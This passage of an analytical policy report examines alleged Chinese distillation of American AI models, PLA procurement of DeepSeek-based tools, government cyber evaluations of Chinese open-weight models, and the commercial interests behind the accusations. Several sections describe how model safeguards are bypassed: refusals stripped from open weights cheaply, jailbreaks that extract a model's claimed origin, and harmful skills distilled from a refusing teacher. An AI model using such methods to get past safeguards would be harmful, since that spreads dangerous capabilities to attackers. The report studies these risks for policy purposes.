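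A cluster just below that size could repeat V3's final training run in about five months if it worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's. Initial training for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has four times as many parameters as V3, would probably take far too long to be practical, and so would a long programme of reinforcement learning. But the cluster could train a V3-sized student on all 13 million of MiniMax's exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each, in about 31 hours.

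## Whether distilled capabilities reach militaries or escape safeguards

Getting around the chip controls would matter most to American security if the resulting models reached people who could do serious harm with them, such as members of China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) or criminals anywhere who download a Chinese model with weak safeguards. There is a lot of evidence about both groups, but little of it concerns distillation.

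### How civilian AI reaches the Chinese military

China's leaders have tried since the 1970s to connect the civilian economy with the defence industry. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began pushing military manufacturers to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. It also encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the PLA and makes it easier for them to bid for military contracts.

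*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, though state-owned groups and research institutes with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. The researchers could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused this mix. The awards with published values came to $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year, and the data excluded anything classified.

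A PLA unit can download DeepSeek's weights, or pay a small contractor to install them, without asking DeepSeek, so military use of a model is weak evidence that its developer works with the armed forces.

### What the PLA has asked for

Companies usually win these contracts by answering a public request. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found and translated the requests using keyword searches and an OpenAI model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

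The PLA wanted software to forecast unrest from news and social media, recognise submarines by their sound, work out satellites' orbits, and produce deepfakes from a library of real faces and voices. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests experiments rather than finished systems. Probasco and colleagues stress that it is impossible to tell from the requests whether anyone delivered a working product or how well it performed.

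This is strong evidence that the PLA wants AI for a wide range of military work, but weak evidence about distillation. Many of the requests involve sonar, radar or satellite images, and training on Claude's answers to programming questions would do little for a sonar system. Nearly all of the requests also came before the models that distillation is supposed to have improved. The collection ends in the month DeepSeek released V3, and the American agencies date most of the alleged distillation to 2025 and 2026.

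McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives later examples. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would use DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack". In August 2025 another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. Other requests involved controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and preparing propaganda for a "psychological attack".

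### DeepSeek in military and police work

The PLA sought tools built on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents over about six months of 2025, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a report from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that this is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Taiwan News (2025) reported that Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that year. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

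There is less evidence about what the PLA does with the models. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the PLA was using DeepSeek for non-combat tasks. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judged that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but it based this on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system. A senior figure at the institute that designs Chinese fighter jets said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research.

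Chinese police forces are also testing DeepSeek for analysing surveillance video, combining case files and advising officers on the street. Most of these projects are still pilots, and the police mainly use it to draft documents. Cheung and Lau describe adoption across the military and police as "nascent".

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some complain that R1 is too large for small drones, and that V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others praise DeepSeek for needing relatively little computing power and running on Huawei's chips, which matters to an army that expects to lose access to American ones. Those advantages come from DeepSeek's own engineering and its decision to publish the weights, not from training on an American model's answers.

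### The missing link

Distillation strengthens the PLA only if American models' answers improve a skill in a Chinese model and the PLA uses that skill to do something it could not have done otherwise. The procurement documents show only that the PLA wants to use the models. McFaul and Bresnick describe distillation as "an additional channel" through which American technology reaches the PLA, but they do not examine it. They have better evidence for their main argument, which is about chips. DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia hardware, so a PLA unit that runs V3 benefits from American chips.

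One of their examples shows how hard it is to trace a skill to its origin. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and an Alibaba model for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of Llama, Meta's American open-weight model, that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. If so, much of its ability came from Llama and some came from DeepSeek's own research. Answers taken from OpenAI may also have contributed, but the procurement request does not show how much.

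The case that distillation has helped militaries is stronger for some tasks than for others. Several open-weight models can translate documents, so the unit that wanted translations probably gained little from any distillation. The Anhui training ground is more worrying because attacking computers takes programming skill, which several of the accused companies allegedly sought from Claude.

A Reuters review of military papers and patents came closer to a direct link, finding that Chinese military researchers had themselves used American models to train defence systems. However, a paper or patent does not establish that the PLA has put the system into service, or that a Chinese model would have worked less well as the teacher.

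To close the gap, investigators would need a military document that names the exact model version. They could then check whether its developer had been extracting the relevant skill from an American model before that version came out. They would also need to run the military task on the Chinese model and on the best alternatives available to the PLA, including American open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. If the alternatives performed about as well, distillation would have given the PLA little that it needed. If only the accused company's model could do the task, and a version trained without answers from American models could not, the case for a military threat would be strong.

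### Government tests of Chinese models

The evidence on safeguards is better because officials can download an open-weight model and test it. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber skills, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

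| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

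GLM-5.2 roughly kept up on GPQA, a public test that developers have used for years, but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. As with Kimi K3, this pattern does not show whether the model was distilled.

Two weeks later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

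The institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected organisations than to a well-run bank.

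In August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated and pointed to K3's failures on ExploitBench. But K3 was an older model from a different company, so its failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

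The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote that an American AI developer had since found Z.AI's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The developer has an interest in portraying a Chinese rival as dangerous, but government testers also rated Z.AI's model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

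GLM-5.3 may be the best evidence for the argument that distillation spreads dangerous skills. The American agencies accuse Z.AI of having distilled Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Its improvement therefore came from further training, not from a bigger model. That training could have included answers from American models, but reinforcement learning could produce the same improvement without them, because a program can check automatically whether an attack worked.

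### Where the weak safeguards come from

Chinese models vary in how permissive they are. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated malicious purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. The biology test measured how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, but not whether they were accurate, so it cannot show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks in the joint study.

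Distillation could weaken a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which further training made models less safe even when the data was harmless. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team saw a small decline on one of its three safety tests. But training on examples written by people can also make a model less safe, so the effect is not specific to copying Claude. A developer can also add safety training afterwards.

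CAISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused more biology questions than other Chinese models, although the agencies accuse Z.AI, like its rivals, of distilling Claude and GPT. Z.AI also decided on its own to delay GLM-5.3. These differences suggest that a model's safeguards depend more on its developer's choices than on the origin of its training data.

The industry's record on publishing safety tests fits this explanation. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The nine developers include ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which are not among the six companies in the agencies'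 advisory, so limited disclosure is not confined to the alleged distillers.

Some American safeguards cannot be distilled because they are not part of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate filters on their servers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave these filters out, and can also train the model to stop refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites researchers who removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama for less than $200, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for Z.AI's model at a few thousand dollars. Distillation played no part in the Llama case. Even if a Chinese developer copied all of Claude's refusals, others would soon remove them once it published the weights.

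### Whether a safeguarded teacher can pass on dangerous skills

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) found that open-weight models can gain ability relevant to chemical weapons from a frontier model whose safeguards are working. The experiment suggests that a student model can learn to answer dangerous questions even when its teacher refuses them.

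The experiment strengthens the security argument where it had looked weak, by making it plausible that distillation can spread dangerous chemistry as well as hacking skills. It also means American companies cannot rely on refusals alone to prevent that spread.

It does not show that this has happened in the Chinese flagship models. The researchers were looking for hazardous ability, whereas the accused companies seem mostly to have collected answers on programming, mathematics and using software tools. The student models were also far smaller than Kimi K3. A larger model may already know much of the chemistry from its initial training, so an American teacher model might add less.

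### What publishing the weights adds

For people who want to misuse a model, the counterfactual uplift from distillation depends on what else they could download:

$$U = S_{\text{published}} - \max\left(S_{\text{without American answers}},\; S_{\text{best other open model}}\right)$$

In the joint study, Moonshot's K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 24%. However much Moonshot learned from Claude, distillation therefore added at most 8 percentage points to what an attacker could do on this test. If K3 would have scored 28% without Claude's answers, distillation added only 4. K3's lead would probably be brief, because Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July and Z.AI planned to release those of the more capable GLM-5.3 about a month later.

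But the agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too. If both companies trained on answers from American models, GLM-5.2 is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of Moonshot's distillation, but not the effect of distillation as a whole. Without any distillation, both models might have been worse, and the best open model might have scored well below 24%. So although the uplift from each company's distillation is small, the combined uplift could be larger. Nobody knows how good Chinese open models would be if none of their developers had used American models' answers.

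In cybersecurity, much of the harm from distillation comes from giving defenders less time. UK AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models lets defenders with access to the best closed systems act before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Suppose distillation cut the lag of Chinese open models from seven months to five. Defenders would have two fewer months to find and repair flaws. That could be serious for a hospital that updates its computers twice a year, even though attackers would eventually have caught up anyway.

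Attacks in South Korea may be an early example of the danger. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that criminals can already use open-weight models in serious attacks, but it doesn't show that distillation made this one possible. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro would score 32% on its hacking puzzles, below GLM-5.2's 39.3%, so an attacker without DeepSeek could have downloaded a model at least as good.

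Publishing weights is also very hard to reverse. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), other developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Withdrawing the originals would not remove these copies. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems, so persuading one of them to stop would leave attackers with several alternatives. In 2024 the US government concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them as they improved. Since then, an open-weight model has become able to complete a simulated attack on a company network, so that conclusion should be reexamined, whether or not the models were distilled.

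Stopping distillation and delaying the release of weights would protect against different people. If a Chinese company distilled Claude but kept its model private, criminals couldn't download it, though the company could still supply it to the PLA. If a company developed the same abilities through its own research and then published the weights, both criminals and the PLA could use the model.

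## How companies' interests shape the policy arguments

Every remedy in this dispute would help some businesses and hurt others. Stopping distillation would mainly protect American developers that charge for their models, while keeping the weights of Chinese models private would hurt American companies that now run those models for free. A security argument needs closer scrutiny when it supports the remedy that would be most profitable for its author.

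### What each party stands to gain or lose

| Party | Blocking fraudulent accounts | Sanctions on accused developers | Limits on American use of Chinese models | Tighter chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Less copying, but some lost sales | Weaker rivals | Best protection for prices | Weaker rivals, perhaps more chips to buy |
| Nvidia | Little direct effect | Fewer Chinese customers | Fewer model makers to supply | Lost sales in China |
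| American users of Chinese models | Free models may improve more slowly | New releases may stop | Higher bills at once | Free models may improve more slowly |
| Chinese developers | Lose teacher models | Lose suppliers and investors | Lose American users | Lose computing power |
| US administration | Little diplomatic cost | Possible retaliation | Opposition from American business | Less to offer in trade talks |

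According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that people who copy or distill its models could erode what sets its products apart and help competitors launch cheaper ones. The warning appeared in its S-1 of 26 October 2026, a filing in which a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business. Anthropic also mentioned missing safety controls and national security there. In February, by contrast, it had explained why distillation matters almost entirely in terms of safeguards, foreign militaries and export controls. Lawyers put every risk they can think of into an S-1, so the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic's main concern is commercial, but it confirms that the commercial concern is real.

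Anthropic also has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and at that rate it would need nearly 12 years of sales to pay for them. Anthropic is counting on much higher sales, which cheap models threaten. *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?*, a post on Vested Finance's investor blog, describes how the software company Databricks saves money by calling a frontier model only when a cheaper one gets stuck. If a customer spending $1 million a year on Claude moved nine-tenths of that work elsewhere, Anthropic would keep only $100,000 of the revenue.

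Ending distillation would win back only the part of that loss that distillation caused. If a Chinese model would have been good enough for the easy nine-tenths without distillation, the customer wouldn't return. Anthropic's commercial stake therefore depends on the same thing as the security argument, which is how much better distillation makes Chinese models than they would otherwise have been. The company gains if officials believe the difference is large.

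OpenAI is in much the same position and is also preparing to sell shares. Google has less to lose, because it earns most of its money from advertising, makes its own AI chips and owns part of Anthropic. It would still benefit from better sharing of information about fraudulent accounts, especially if, as reported, Moonshot has turned to its models.

Nvidia's interests are almost the opposite. It sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it does better with many model makers than with a few. Google and Amazon already make chips for the leading American developers, which gives Nvidia another reason to want customers elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, as Fedasiuk recounts. Nvidia also benefits if people believe Chinese developers are catching up through their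 own ingenuity rather than by relying on answers from American models and smuggled chips, because the first explanation makes chip controls look futile and the second makes them look worth tightening.

Many American companies want cheap models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has confirmed that it uses Chinese models for this reason, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*. The search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These companies benefit from any distillation that improved the models, even if it involved deception. Fedasiuk describes engineers who rely on Chinese models and maintain that nothing improper has happened to American intellectual property. That view is too generous to the Chinese developers, given the evidence of fraudulent accounts.

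Chinese developers would lose a cheap supply of answers if they lost grey-market access to Claude. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that grey-market customers pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several users. Anthropic would have a business reason to close such accounts even if nobody used Claude's answers to train a model.

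The Trump administration wants to punish the distillation of frontier models without disrupting its trade talks with Beijing. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", yet the administration has held off on listing DeepSeek. A threat can be useful in negotiations even if nobody carries it out. Officials therefore have a reason to make strong public accusations and delay acting on them, whatever they think of the evidence.

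### Lobbying on distillation and chips

American companies must report each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and on which subjects. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million, while Nvidia spent $1.25 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Nvidia increased its lobbying spending sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million that year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* links such spending to friendlier policies, including the reversal of a ban on selling advanced chips to China. The timing is consistent with that link, but these sums are tiny for companies of this size and don't show that lobbying changed the decision.

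The subjects Anthropic lobbied on are more informative than the amounts it spent. In its first-quarter report, the company mentioned distillation only together with export controls. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter kept those entries and added a separate one for distillation. Its lobbyists had also begun contacting the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List, and the Treasury Department, which runs most financial sanctions. That looks like a campaign for penalties, but Anthropic had another urgent reason to talk to Commerce, because the department placed Claude Fable under export controls that June. The reports list subjects and bills but not what the lobbyists asked for.

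A company may also have raised an issue with the government that its lobbying disclosure doesn't name. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists broad subjects such as cybersecurity and copyright. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found similar subjects in OpenAI's next filing, which covered the quarter when the company wrote to Congress about DeepSeek.

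Anthropic and Nvidia have lobbied on the same rules with opposite interests. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make American chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing power, so the law could shorten its wait for chips as well as slow its Chinese rivals. The law would also give Nvidia less freedom to choose its customers.

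### "Industrial espionage"

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The paper called unauthorised distillation "systematic industrial espionage" and suggested that Congress pass "a legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal". A company can want a clearer law for good reasons, but asking for one implies that current law may not clearly prohibit what the paper calls espionage. "Espionage" normally means obtaining secrets, and lawyers dispute whether a model's answers contain any. Sokhansanj grants that words like "theft" are effective rhetoric but argues that they misdescribe what a distiller does.

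Anthropic's paper also defines "distillation attacks" narrowly, as something that "China-based labs" do with fraudulent accounts. An American developer that did the same thing would fall outside the definition, which makes the practice look foreign before anyone has examined who does it.

In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the distillation campaigns as "backed by an authoritarian state" in a statement on the company's website. Two months later, American intelligence agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. State backing would make the campaigns a hostile act by a government rather than a company's misconduct.

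Opponents of restrictions choose their words just as carefully. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce uses the phrase "mutual learning", which leaves out the false names on the accounts used for distillation.

### Who holds the usage records

Anthropic keeps its customers' conversations on its own servers, so it decides which campaigns to investigate, how to count them and what to publish. In its June letter to lawmakers about Alibaba, the company reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Uren quotes the company calling this the "largest known distillation attack". Outsiders cannot check that ranking, because it covers only campaigns that providers have detected and chosen to disclose.

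In the letter, Anthropic also went beyond what the records can show, describing such campaigns as a "massive subsidy" to the country's rivals, paid for by the hundreds of billions of dollars that Americans have spent on developing AI. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $2.9 million. They could be worth far more than that to Alibaba, but neither the number of exchanges nor the total budget of American AI research can establish their value.

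Anthropic has some reason to understate how much distillation it missed, as well as reason to overstate it. When it accuses others of distillation, it also admits that thousands of false accounts got past its checks. In its S-1, the company warned that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology could bring regulatory action and lost business. Outsiders can't tell which incentive is stronger.

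### A paper released during a summit

Anthropic published *2028* while President Trump was in China. Congress was debating export controls and chip licences at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026). Anthropic argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, and that the opportunity might not last. Fudan University reported that, after the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged Trump's announcement that certain chips could be sold to China.

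The official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed". The timing makes sense, because a company that wants to influence a decision on chips will speak up while the president is discussing it. Nvidia could make its case too, since Huang was on the trip, according to *Anthropic vs China*, a post on a website for programmers. The date shows that Anthropic wanted to affect policy, but a company that sincerely feared Chinese AI would have chosen the same week.

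*2028* announced no new distillation campaign, so Anthropic was free to choose when to publish it. Anthropic had less freedom over the timing of the Alibaba letter, which came within about three weeks of the end of the activity it described. The letter also came a few weeks after Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft of its S-1. That is weak evidence of a commercial plan, because a company about to sell shares gains from showing that it defends its technology, but also frightens investors by announcing that a rival has been copying its product.

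Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, objects to the urgency of Anthropic's argument. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 when he wrote a similar essay in January 2025, and that the deadline has since moved to 2028. Ding argues that Anthropic uses a short deadline to create a sense of emergency. His historical research suggests that technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies. AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote, so a short timetable now looks less like a sales tactic than he suggested. But he is right that urgency favours whoever has a policy ready, and that people check claims less when they are made in a hurry.

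### Silence about American distillers

Anthropic's contract terms prohibit customers of any nationality from training competing models without its approval, yet the companies it accused by name in February and June are all Chinese. According to Lambert, American startups also distill models, and court proceedings revealed that xAI had distilled OpenAI's.

There are innocent reasons for the difference. An American startup that distills Claude under its own name has broken a contract but has not hidden its identity, and it is unlikely to supply the Chinese military. There are also commercial reasons, because startups are customers and accusing them would be bad for business.

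Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many accounts it has closed for distillation by American companies, or how much those accounts collected, so readers can't compare them with the Chinese campaigns. If the numbers were similar, the Chinese campaigns would look more like common industry practice, and the case against them would rest even more on fraud and military use. Anthropic could publish the totals by country without naming anyone.

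### The remedies they ask for

In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese AI companies "do not compete for global market share outside of a narrow group of autocracies". That outcome would improve both American security and Anthropic's sales. Readers can separate the security interest from the commercial one by asking whether a remedy would still make sense if the company proposing it earned nothing from it.

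Chip controls pass this test fairly easily, because they would slow the development of models for the Chinese military whether or not anyone had distilled Claude. Sharing signs of fraudulent accounts also passes. A law banning distillation itself does much worse, because it would protect Anthropic from American startups that pose no military threat.

In his July statement, Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop people planning attacks, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said a ban would shield American AI companies from competitors, but that he had never sought such protection. He also called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

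He asked instead for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Those tests would apply to Claude too, so Anthropic would bear some of the cost. But the tests could still help Anthropic compete with developers of open-weight models, who can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. Those limits are a real security concern, and they would also make it harder for these developers to pass a test of how easily people could misuse a model.

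In *2028*, Anthropic asked the government to help AI companies detect distillers but didn't propose legally requiring those companies to verify their customers. Such a requirement would address fraudulent access directly, and the companies would pay for it. Nvidia's support for open models makes sense for researchers and small companies whether or not Nvidia profits, but it is harder to make that case for selling more advanced chips to China.

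### Evidence that the motive is not only commercial

Anthropic has given up revenue over China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, as Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. The policy was new because it banned customers by ownership. Semafor called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's products were already unavailable there, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted.

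Anthropic gave up 4% of its revenue by banning Chinese-controlled customers, which a company that cared only about this year's sales wouldn't have done. But the ban also served a longer-term business interest, since slowing a future competitor can be worth the lost revenue. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic warned that these customers could help their countries' armed forces, and also that they could distill its models and "compete globally" with American companies. The ban is decent evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings about China, but it doesn't show which of the two dangers worried the company more.

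The agreement of the NSA, CISA and the FBI carries more weight because these agencies have no AI model to sell. The government was not trying to please Anthropic either. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation the US normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Officials who were fighting Anthropic in court still repeated its main accusation. But they also had their own reasons to accuse China, and some of their information came from the companies.

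In July, while Bessent, Kratsios and other senior officials were alleging theft, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, Axios reported. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that they had been. Brockman's caution makes the company's firmer accusations against DeepSeek somewhat more believable. It also makes the certainty that officials expressed that week somewhat harder to believe.

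### Why a motive is not a rebuttal

A shopkeeper who reports a burglary wants the insurance money, and may still have been burgled. An interest gives someone a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true, which makes the claim less informative. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{false})}$$

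The left-hand side is the odds that the claim is true after someone has made it. The right-hand side is the earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely the person was to make the claim if it was true than if it was false. As an example with invented figures, suppose an accusation starts with a 50% chance of being true. A neutral investigator would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the investigator raises the probability to 89%. A company that profits from the accusation might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the company raises the probability only to 60%.

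The company's word is much weaker evidence, but it doesn't push the probability below 50%. Critics who treat Anthropic's interest as proof that it is wrong are mistaken, as are those who dismiss everything Nvidia says about open models because it sells chips. The calculation also shows why repetition can mislead. An agency that only repeats a company's accusation adds almost no evidence, whereas a finding from the agency's own sources adds a great deal.

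A company's interests matter most when only that company can check its claims. Anyone can download a Chinese model and test its safeguards, so Anthropic's motive hardly affects that part of the argument. Its motive matters more when it cites its account records or says how much Chinese developers gained, because outsiders can't check either.

It may be hard to find someone neutral to check the companies' claims. Ding writes that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper either work for the company now, as some former Biden administration officials do, or hope to. Two of the three new lobbyists Anthropic registered in early 2026 had served in that administration. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study how much distillation contributes. CAISI has the expertise and sells nothing, but it is part of the Commerce Department, and that department also decides which chips Nvidia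 may sell to China and which Chinese companies to blacklist.

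## What evidence would separate a security threat from a commercial motive

Whether distillation threatens national security is one question, and why a company says so is another. Anthropic can be right about Chinese distillers even though it would profit from stopping them. The two questions have four possible combinations of answers:

| | Distillation does serious security harm | Distillation does little security harm |
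|---|---|---|
| The accuser mainly fears for security | A sincere and correct warning | An honest mistake |
| The accuser mainly wants to protect its sales | A correct warning from an interested party | A commercial complaint in the language of security |

An official deciding on sanctions needs to know whether the distillation is a security threat or commercial misuse. The accuser's motive matters only because it affects how carefully the official should check the accuser's figures and proposed remedies.

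### Findings that fit both explanations

A finding helps distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds of serious harm after a finding equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the harm is serious divided by its probability if the harm is slight.

Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that distillation does serious harm, which means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The figures here are invented for illustration:

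| Finding | Probability if harm is serious | Probability if harm is slight | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers count millions of exchanges | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| A military system relies on a skill traced to a US model | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| A thorough search finds no such system | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 15% |

Finding a military system would raise the odds of a security threat from 0.25 to 3.75 (0.25 × 15), a probability of 79%. The millions of exchanges barely change the estimate, because a company that only wanted to sell a better chatbot would collect millions of answers too. Even ten independent, equally weak findings would raise the probability only from 20% to 30%. Failing to find a military system also changes the estimate little, because armies hide what they use.

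Much of the published evidence, like the count of exchanges, is consistent with either a security threat or a commercial motive. IAPS cites the PLA's thousands of AI requests and the PLA's interest in DeepSeek as part of its case for government action. But an army would want the best Chinese model it could download whether or not the developer had distilled Claude.

Evidence about where a model's training data came from doesn't show whether the model can do anything dangerous that it otherwise couldn't. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that used jailbreaks to make Chinese models reveal their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude. Cheung also cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the government has found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Even a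 confirmed watermark would be good evidence only that a developer trained on text from American models.

### Six tests

More useful evidence would come from tests on which the explanations disagree:

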